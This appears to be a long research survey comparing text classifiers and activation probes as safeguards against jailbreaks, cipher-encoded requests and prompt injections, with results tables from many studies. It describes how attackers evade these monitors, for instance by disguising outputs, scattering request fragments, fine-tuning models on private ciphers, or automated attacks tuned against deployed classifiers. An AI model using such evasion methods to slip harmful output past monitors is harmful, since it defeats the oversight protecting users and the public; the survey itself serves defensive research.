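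People also attacked the system by hand, and in the first trial 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the strict version. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a less strict version to the public for a week, and one team found a universal jailbreak in the last two days. Some of the most successful methods in that trial disguised the response so that the output classifier didn't recognise it.

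### Reading the response with its prompt

More training or a larger classifier could not have fully closed that gap, because a classifier that reads only the response can lack the information needed to tell whether it is harmful. Suppose the same response follows two different prompts. After the first, its words have their ordinary meaning and the response is harmless. The second prompt gives some of those words another meaning, which makes the response dangerous. The classifier receives identical input in both cases, so it must give both the same score and flag both or neither.

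The input classifier had to classify the prompt before the model processed it. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through ordinary material, and the model combined them only when it began to answer.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in January 2026 reads both the prompt and the response. It can therefore give different scores to the two cases above, and it can detect a response that reassembles a scattered request. The researchers ran their input classifier on the whole exchange, with no special training. The classifier stores its processed version of the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each new piece of the response.

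Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack both the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier. A high-risk failure again means a single method that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| | Older pair | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk failures | 13 | 2 |
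| Failures per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in first week of public use | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier cut the failure rate by a little more than half, from one in about 53,000 queries to one in 113,000, while refusing fewer real conversations than the older pair.

The counts are very small, though. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the 15 failures fell at random among the 921,000 queries, two or fewer would land on the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. A later test adds some support. A system of two exchange classifiers, one small and one larger, had five high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier. Together they had 7 failures in 795,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a split that favourable about 8% of the time. Even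 this calculation overstates the evidence, because testers reuse their own ideas, so their queries aren't independent. The later test also used some new questions and a different payment scheme.

The guarded models also differed. The researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much, because most of the protection comes from the classifier. Sharma and colleagues' figures support this view. On a sample of earlier attacks, safety training alone lowered the success rate from about 16% to 14%, and adding the input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

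A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced. Larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than from reading the prompt and response together. The argument from identical responses shows that context must help in some cases, but the test doesn't measure how much.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

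A disguise also makes the guarded model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues found that two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. These drops are larger than they look because guessing among the four options gives 25%. The model kept only about 15% of its margin over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

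Early research suggested that defenders could count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91% and no sign that more capable models lost less. More recent evidence suggests that they do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used some form of encoding, on five Claude models. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Scores still fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall.

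The most effective attack in the study was an automated one refined against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. It got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the exchange classifier, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the attack influences the classifier while the guarded model ignores it, which is the weakness of a separate monitor described earlier. The set had only 25 requests, but the result is serious for anyone who relies on a text classifier alone. The researchers advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

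### Cost, delay and a weaker classifier

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model now read every response. Anthropic first reduced this cost with the system of two exchange classifiers, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, although the updated main classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3. The small classifier then accounted for 77% of the remaining cost, which made replacing it with a probe appealing.

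OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Small, fast classifiers pick out conversations about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks them against a detailed policy. Even so, in some launches the checking has taken as much as 16% of all computing power.

Classifiers can also make users wait. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, and describes an attempt to shrink one from 7 billion parameters to 67 million, which made it faster but less safe. Developers can avoid most of the delay by classifying the response while the model writes it and stopping the answer if the score gets too high, but some harmful text may get out first. When Sharma and colleagues cut responses off where their classifier would have stopped them, about 1.2% of all jailbreak attempts had already produced harmful information.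 OpenAI sometimes sends the answer and reviews it in the background, which removes the wait but can only limit harm after the user has received the answer.

The hardest objection to answer about text classifiers is that they are usually weaker than the models they guard. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% in an easier set, apparently because they couldn't follow expert material well enough to recognize it as harmless. A weaker classifier may also fail to understand disguised requests. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and Anthropic built its January 2026 text classifier from Haiku 4.5.

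Supporters reply that judging a text is a narrower task than answering it, so a small specialized model can outperform a large general one. OpenAI tested this by giving models several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 43.6%, slightly ahead of the much larger gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%, and the model it was built from scored 32.1%. Sharma and colleagues found that their trained Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier. The jailbreak result is more relevant here because OpenAI's test wasn't about disguised requests.

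A classifier can also flag text it can't decode. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up coded communication, regardless of the content. This also blocks people who use ciphers for harmless reasons, and it doesn't help against recasting, because a harmful request told as a story is still in readable language.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this objection using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to open. A prompt can hide harmful instructions in such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time opens it and follows the instructions, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that these puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. It shows only that some language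 models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter, and the researchers acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived.

An exchange classifier can still catch a disguised request when the response appears. Ball and colleagues prove that filtering responses can fail too, even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but their proof concerns cases where it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. That doesn't include recognisable weapons instructions unless the response is also disguised. The theorem fits the argument for reading activations, because a model that has solved the puzzle must have the contents somewhere in its activations, which a fast text filter can't read, but it doesn't establish that a probe would succeed.

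## Does a probe respond to meaning or to wording?

The case for probes depends on two assumptions: that a disguised request and its plain version share features in the model's activations, and that the probe has learned to detect those features. Training doesn't guarantee the second, because a probe can learn the style of the harmful texts instead. A disguise that changes the style would then get past the probe as easily as it gets past a text classifier.

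Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A classifier relies on something that happens to accompany the label in its training data, instead of the property its developer cares about. Probes are prone to it because activations contain much besides meaning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell which of three kinds of reasoning a question needed, and the probes reached 100% accuracy. But the questions for each kind came from a different benchmark with its own layout. When the researchers removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to chance. Because each kind of reasoning had its own source, removing the effects of source could also have removed any signal about reasoning. The result shows that the original test couldn't separate the two, but the activations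 may still have contained information about reasoning.

### Probes on unfamiliar requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argued that probes for harmful requests have the same fault. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary instructions, using seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at least 98% on new requests from the same two sets but fell sharply on requests from other sets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with each of two harmful training sets.

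| Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On an all-harmful set, accuracy equals recall, so the second probe missed almost every harmful request. The best of the fourteen probes caught 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench.

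The researchers ran three further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they trained simple classifiers that only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, on new requests from the training sources.

Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing their sentence form but not their content. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the false alarm rate on the AdvBench rewrites from 79% to 4%.

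Finally, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

The paraphrasing result is the most convincing of these. Only the phrasing changed, and most of the false alarms disappeared, which is hard to explain unless the probe relied heavily on phrasing. The word-count result is weaker, because it shows that wording alone is enough to pass the easy test, but not that the probes passed it that way. The rewrites are also flawed, because GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that resemble the originals, such as "book" for "bomb", and some of the resulting requests probably made little sense.

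A larger problem is that the training data was narrow. Each probe was trained on one harmful source and one harmless source, with at most 500 prompts from each. The data included no harmless requests with the same form as harmful ones, so form and meaning predicted the labels equally well. The experiments show what a probe learns from such data, but the activations may contain much more information.

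The accuracy figures also depend on a fixed threshold. Tsatsos found that scores can shift between datasets, so some of the collapse in accuracy may come from the threshold. AUROC figures for the unseen sets would have shown how well the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves to classify the requests, three of them were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless sets. The probes had therefore missed a distinction the models could make. But Wang and colleagues didn't report the models' answers on the rewrites or on XSTest, where the probes raised their false alarms, and they didn't compare the probes with a strong dedicated text classifier. Their study gives good reason to distrust high scores from narrow tests, but it can't show which kind of monitor is better.

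### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A fairer test is to train the probe on many sources and evaluate it on one it wasn't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, ordinary harmless text, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in an email or other material for an AI agent to read. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17, then trained a probe on 16 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

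A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in a conventional test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When each dataset in turn was held out of training and used for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the probe ranked 8.8% of harmful-harmless pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%. The drop in AUROC was about the same for Gemma 3 27B and roughly twice as large for two small Qwen models.

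The conventional test is easy partly because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can infer the label of a prompt from one of these by recognizing which dataset it came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero and many of them interpretable. For each feature j, he compared its weight in a probe trained on everything with its weight when dataset i was missing:

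retention(j) = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.15, and its usefulness depended mostly on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 on Gemma. But removing those 14 features barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop.

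None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, apparently because some of those directions also help detect attacks.

Broad training still helped. On the same Llama 3.1 8B model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench, while Fomin's caught 91% without having trained on it. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 8% and 29%, while Fomin's caught 43%. Part of the improvement came from similar datasets in the training data, since Fomin's probe was trained on HarmBench when tested on AdvBench, and vice versa. When he left both datasets out of training, detection across the two fell from 71% to 45%.

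Fomin's comparison of the probe with text classifiers had mixed results. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.0% of the harmless prompts, and PromptGuard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injections, flagged 0.4%. The table compares each classifier with the probe at the same false positive rate.

| Share caught | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% false positives | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, 0.4% false positives |
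|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections in emails and documents | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

On everything except plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard 3 is built to detect, the probe clearly beat Llama Guard 3 but lost to PromptGuard 2. Fomin claims in his introduction that the probe beats both on injections at equal false positive rates, but his figures for PromptGuard 2 contradict this. At that stricter false positive rate, which is closer to what a public service needs, the probe missed four out of five jailbreaks.

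A probe can outperform the model it reads, but not on every task. When Llama 3.1 8B itself was asked whether each prompt was safe, it flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones. At that false positive rate, it caught more plain harmful requests than the probe (86% against 67%), about as many jailbreaks (60% against 63%), and far fewer injections (7% against 65%). Adding examples to the question raised the share of injections it caught to 46%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same rate.

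Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues ran a similar test in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), using eleven collections that covered both unsafe content and violations of written regulations. A direction in activation space and a word-count classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728 on the held-out collections, but they differed widely on some kinds of text. On regulatory cases with the stated outcome removed, the activations scored 0.78 and word counts scored 0.52, close to chance. On a set of legal questions, word counts scored 0.87 and the activations 0.55. So activations can carry a signal that word counts miss, but a probe won't necessarily find it on every kind of text.

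### Two requests on one topic

Leaving out a dataset changes the topic, style and source at once. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) isolates meaning more closely by comparing pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be for help deploying malware and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Schwarz had language models draft the requests, then checked and labeled them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs, and three others bring the total to 450.

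Each probe was the difference between a model's average activations on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and on 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful AdvBench requests and then left it unchanged. The probes for five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 pairs. The Llama 3.1 8B probe caught all 70 harmful requests but also blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. That version of Llama had been modified not to refuse, but the probe for an unmodified Mistral model also blocked 69. The Qwen 2.5 32B probe blocked the fewest legitimate requests, at 48.

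Yet within each pair, the harmful request usually scored higher, in 58 of 70 pairs for Llama and 65 for Qwen 2.5 32B. A simplified example shows how a probe can rank pairs correctly and still have no useful threshold. Suppose each score is the sum of a large part that depends on the topic and a small part that depends on the action:

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
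| Fraud | 6 | 5 |
| Burglary | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one in every pair. But requests to a live service arrive without a partner for comparison, so the same threshold has to work for all of them. Catching all three harmful requests requires a threshold below 3, which also blocks the legitimate requests about malware and fraud. A threshold of 8 allows every legitimate request but catches only one harmful one. Across all nine combinations of a harmful and a legitimate request, the harmful one scores higher in six, an AUROC of 0.67.

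In this example, ordinary instructions about recipes or holidays would have a topic part near zero. A low threshold therefore works perfectly on a broad test, and the fault appears only when the test includes legitimate requests on dangerous topics.

Choosing a better threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz set it using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other kinds of probe trained on the same data had the opposite problem, blocking at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

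Alarming words alone don't explain these failures. At the same thresholds, Schwarz's probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, the set on which Wang and colleagues found false alarm rates of 40% to 80%. The probes also picked up more than word choice, since they ranked 83% to 93% of the pairs correctly, while two classifiers that counted words or short runs of characters, trained on the same data, ranked only 59% and 70% correctly. Some of the probe's score reflects what the user wants done, though most of it may reflect the topic.

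Schwarz tested sensitivity to form more directly by mechanically changing how requests were written. Qwen 2.5 32B could still pick out the harmful request in a pair about 98% of the time. But the probe's scores fell below the threshold for 33% to 37% of the harmful requests that it had originally flagged and that the model identified reliably. The probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the changes made every request longer than that, so some of these misses may be due to text the probe never read.

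The pairs aren't perfectly matched. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels but found the same request form in only 72% of its comparisons. A word-count classifier trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the others, so wording still distinguished the harmful requests from the legitimate ones, though the cues were different from those in the original training data.

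### Adding harder harmless examples

Defenders of probes reply that these failures come from the training data and that better data can fix them. Schwarz's study offers some support. A second group of probes was trained on about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, these probes caught 61 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests in the main set and blocked 9 to 18 of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of the legitimate ones. However, Schwarz also changed how these probes pooled and processed activations, and chose them because they had already ranked the pairs well, so the broader data may explain only part of these results.

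In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran a cleaner experiment that changed only the training data. Their probes read an AI agent's activations just after the agent receives a tool's output, such as an email, and flag the output if it contains an injection. In the standard data, injections tend to come at predictable points in the conversation and make the tool output longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length detected injections with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

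Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example for each attack. A clean twin is the same point in the same conversation without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone no longer indicated an attack. The table shows the share of texts that the same type of probe flagged with and without the new data, as a median across six models.

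| Text | Familiar applications: standard data | Familiar applications: added data | New applications: standard data | New applications: added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (harmless) | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes (harmless) | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Instructions to a human reader (harmless) | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

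In applications the probe had seen during training, false alarms fell sharply and detection hardly changed. In new applications, false alarms also fell, but the probe detected fewer of the unformatted attacks. Part of that loss arose because the probe's scores were lower overall, so fewer attacks reached the threshold.

Each kind of example mostly fixed the shortcut it was designed for. With only clean twins added, the probe still flagged 89% of the look-alikes, and with only look-alikes added, it still flagged 37% of the clean twins. In familiar applications, it also flagged a third of the harmless instructions to a human reader, which were never in the training data. A developer can therefore remove known shortcuts, but an attacker may find others. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attacks aimed at the probe.

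Another remedy changes what the model does before the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This builds on Tillman and Mossing's method, but the model doesn't have to process the message again. It processes the instruction on a temporary branch, which the system discards before writing the answer.

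On datasets left out of training, instructing the model to classify messages raised the probe's average AUROC by up to about 4 points, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, it rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining the labels, improved AUROC about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", though the named labels helped more at a 1% false positive rate. Because the meaningless labels worked so well, David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

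### The same faults in text classifiers

Text classifiers also learn from labeled examples, so they can pick up the same kinds of shortcut. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, the added examples improved a text-only filter too, so better training data doesn't by itself give probes an advantage. Large text classifiers can also fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks but 33.8% on newly written prompts, a drop similar to some in *False Sense of Security*. The new set had only 145 prompts, and according to the study, the classifier may have trained on some of the public ones.

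*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) traces one shortcut in text classifiers to their training data. In two widely used training sets, responses to harmful prompts that contain refusal wording almost always have a "harmless" label. Classifiers trained on them learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard show the same weakness.

Sadhu and colleagues gave probes and text classifiers a written rule and a case to judge, then deleted the rule or replaced it with another. Accuracy stayed the same for both kinds of monitor, because they responded to whether the case looked like a violation in general. This is expected for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which don't receive the rule as input. But one text classifier designed to apply written policies also rarely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced the relevant clause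 with one that permitted the conduct, even though it identified the relevant clause over 90% of the time. In a further test, the same case was a violation under one rule and allowed under another, so monitors needed both the rule and the case to determine the answer. Models that reasoned step by step could do this, but none of the fast monitors could, whether they read text or activations.

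## Does detection depend on the model understanding encoded text?

Better training data helps a probe only if the guarded model's activations contain the meaning of the request. For encoded text, that depends on whether the model can decode it. If the model can't read a cipher, its activations probably reflect little beyond the characters themselves. A text classifier may be able to read a cipher that the guarded model can't, or the reverse.

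### Four cases

| | Text classifier can decode | Text classifier can't decode |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model can decode | Either monitor could detect the harm | Only the probe could detect the harm |
| Guarded model can't decode | Only the text classifier could detect the harm | Neither could detect more than the presence of an encoding |

A probe's advantage should be largest when the guarded model can decode the text and the classifier can't. This case is also the most dangerous, because the model can give a useful answer while the classifier fails to flag the request. It may become common, because companies tend to build classifiers from smaller models, which Zhu and colleagues found can fail on ciphers that larger ones decode. The advantage shrinks if the model answers in plain English, which an exchange classifier can read.

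When the guarded model can't decode a disguised request, failing to detect it matters less because the attack usually fails. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* left out one common cipher because none of the tested models could decode it. A company might still want to catch the attempt, since the same user may return with an encoding that works.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, the ability to decode text is a matter of degree. In the same study, two Qwen models could decode another common encoding, but only about a fifth of their responses to 150 encoded requests were noticeably harmful. Second, a classifier's verdict doesn't depend only on decoding. Anthropic's classifiers block coded communication regardless of its content.

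A classifier can also fail to flag text that it has partly understood. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for this in two open text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each classifier's activations for plain prompts, then applied it to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 encodings. Under one encoding that left the letters intact, the probe detected harm but the classifier answered "safe" for about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3 and about 7 with WildGuard. More safety training might fix misses like these.

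On genuine ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts. Because the probes gave no reliable reading on these ciphers, Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the classifiers failed to decode them. The two classifiers also differed sharply under one change to the characters, where Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none.

### The CIFR benchmark

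*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the case that favours probes. Its benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), concerns services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A malicious customer could train the model to understand a private encoding and answer harmful requests in it. The guarded model can use every encoding in the benchmark, because the researchers removed two stronger ciphers that it couldn't handle.

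All the fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The monitor was a linear probe that read the activation at the last token in layer 32, although most middle layers worked almost as well. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from eight fine-tuned models, four made for ordinary purposes and four for encodings. They then tested it on new requests in those four encodings, two new variants of the same families, and one encoding from a family absent from the probe's training data.

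They compared the probe with three alternatives. The first was OpenAI's moderation service, a small text classifier. The second was a trusted outside model, a version of Claude Sonnet that no customer had fine-tuned, prompted to look for harmful content and ciphers. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, prompted to judge whether the input was safe. The encoded test sets contained only harmful requests, so the paper's accuracy figures are recall.

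| Encoding | Probe's training | Probe | Trusted outside model | Fine-tuned model | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for letters | Included | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Scrambled alphabet A | Included | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Scrambled alphabet B | Included | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Message hidden in verse A | Included | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Scrambled alphabet C | New variant | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
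| Message hidden in verse B | New variant | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid cipher | New family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

On seven sets of ordinary tasks, error rates ranged from 0% to 0.4% for the probe, 0.1% to 14% for the fine-tuned model, 0.3% to 17% for the trusted model, and 0.2% to 34% for the moderation service. These are false positive rates if the sets contain only harmless prompts. But the benchmark includes some plain harmful requests for the models made for ordinary purposes, so some of the errors may be misses. Misses would explain the moderation service's figures better than false positives on a third of ordinary questions would.

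The moderation service failed almost completely, as expected from the four cases for a classifier that can't decode the text. The trusted model caught every request in the five recognizable ciphers and slightly outperformed the probe on two of the three new encodings. It could do this without decoding anything, because it was instructed to treat encoded harmful content as unsafe and to flag anything doubtful. The probe's entire lead over the trusted model comes from the two encodings that hide a message in verse, where there is little sign that anything is encoded.

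This difference isn't visible in the averages. Across the seven encodings, the probe's mean recall was 99.4% and the trusted model's was 89.5%. Youstra and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at the probe.

### Detecting harm or detecting an encoding

The benchmark's biggest weakness is that it has no harmless encoded requests, so a monitor that flagged anything encoded would catch every encoded attack and raise no false alarms. The results therefore can't show whether the probe detected harm or only the encoding. Youstra and colleagues left out such requests because they treated harmless use of a maliciously fine-tuned model as undefined.

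The probe may have learned another shortcut, which was to recognise how a model had been fine-tuned. Its encoded examples came from models fine-tuned to use encodings, and its harmless examples came from models fine-tuned for other purposes. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can shift its activations on any input.

Youstra and colleagues also varied the probe's training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on new ciphers. Adding one family of encodings improved it greatly, and further families brought smaller gains. They concluded that the probe was learning a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the encoding. But a probe learning to recognise encoded text would improve in the same way.

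Two later studies included harmless encoded prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a harmfulness direction found on plain prompts separated encoded harmful prompts from encoded harmless ones almost perfectly in four models. This is not strong evidence for probes, because the encoded prompts were versions of the same prompts used to find the direction. When a model can decode a prompt, its activations for the plain and encoded versions are similar, so a probe can score well by matching encoded prompts to their plain versions. With new prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811.

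Zhang and colleagues found the same problem inside the text classifiers. The probe's highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when they tested it on new prompts, compared with 0.935 for new prompts in plain text. They also found a difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts, which encoding preserved. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings still seemed readable as the researchers added checks.

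| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison with prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Score must clearly exceed scores on undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| New prompts only | 3 | 4 |

At least 10 of the original 17 and 7 of the original 12 were false, because the language models underlying the classifiers couldn't decode those encodings at all. For each classifier, one of the remaining encodings only reorders the words, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control.

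These results don't carry over directly to CIFR. Youstra and colleagues used different requests for training and testing, so their probe couldn't rely on remembered prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained each probe on only about 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts after setting half aside, and more training prompts might have produced a better probe. Still, an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.85 is far from 99% recall, and it comes from the comparison that CIFR lacks.

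### Harm readable in many directions

A disguise that hides a request along one direction may leave it visible along others. To see how many directions carried the signal, Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the part of every activation that lay along its direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, each removal is:

new h = h − (h·u)u

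Suppose harmful texts have activations near (3, 1) and harmless texts near (0, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction sets that number to zero, leaving the activations near (0, 1) and (0, 0). A new probe can still separate them using the second number, provided the texts in each group don't vary too much. Because an activation has thousands of numbers, removal and retraining can be repeated many times.

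Youstra and colleagues repeated the procedure for 500 directions, each at right angles to the ones before. The probes still separated the test texts almost perfectly after 100 directions and did better than chance until around 300. The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace with many dimensions, and that any one probe may miss harm that shows up in other directions.

This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction controls refusal, because information can be readable along many directions in a model even if the model doesn't use them all. It also suggests that several probes on different directions would be harder to evade than one. But it has the same weakness as the main CIFR result. If the harmful and harmless texts differ in encoding and come from differently fine-tuned models, those differences could also be readable along a hundred directions.

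The researchers tried to show that the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations. Large additions made the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, and hardly changed its response to a harmless one. However, adding and subtracting the first direction both had this effect, which looks more like general disruption of refusal than control over the model's representation of harmfulness. The published examples also cover only two prompts.

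### The same text, before and after the model can read it

A better way to separate harm from encoding is to keep the encoded text the same and change only the model's ability to read it. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on plain text performed near or below chance on encoded text the model couldn't read, but detected harm well once the model could read it.

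*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with five ciphers that change or rearrange individual characters. The researchers trained a probe on plain text with Llama 3.1 8B to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They then applied it unchanged to encoded text, using both the original model and versions that could read the ciphers. AUROC was about 0.60 with the original model and up to 0.989 with the versions that could read the ciphers, close to the probe's 0.999 on plain text.

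This is the strongest evidence that detection depends on decoding. The probe never trained on encoded text, so it couldn't have learned to treat encodings as harmful. A probe that reacted only to strange characters should also have reacted to them in the original model. The result doesn't show what part of the meaning the probe detects. Schwarz found that much of a probe's score can come from the topic, and a probe that flagged any discussion of pathogens would also improve once the model could read the text. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probes still do worse on long, legitimate conversations full of technical terms.

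A probe like this scores the same encoded text differently depending on whether the guarded model understands it. This helps a company stop harmful answers, but it makes the probe a poor tool for finding people whose attempts fail.

Models are also likely to understand more encodings over time. Youstra and colleagues found that small models such as Llama 3.1 8B reasoned poorly in a cipher even after fine-tuning, but that larger models had a smaller gap between plain and encoded performance. As guarded models improve, more encoded requests will give a probe something to detect.

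### Where in the prompt the signal appears

Even when the model understands a harmful request, a probe can fail to detect the harm because it reads the wrong token. The CIFR probe, like many others, reads only the last token. This takes little compute, and the last token's activation can draw on everything before it, but that activation may not contain a clear sign of harm.

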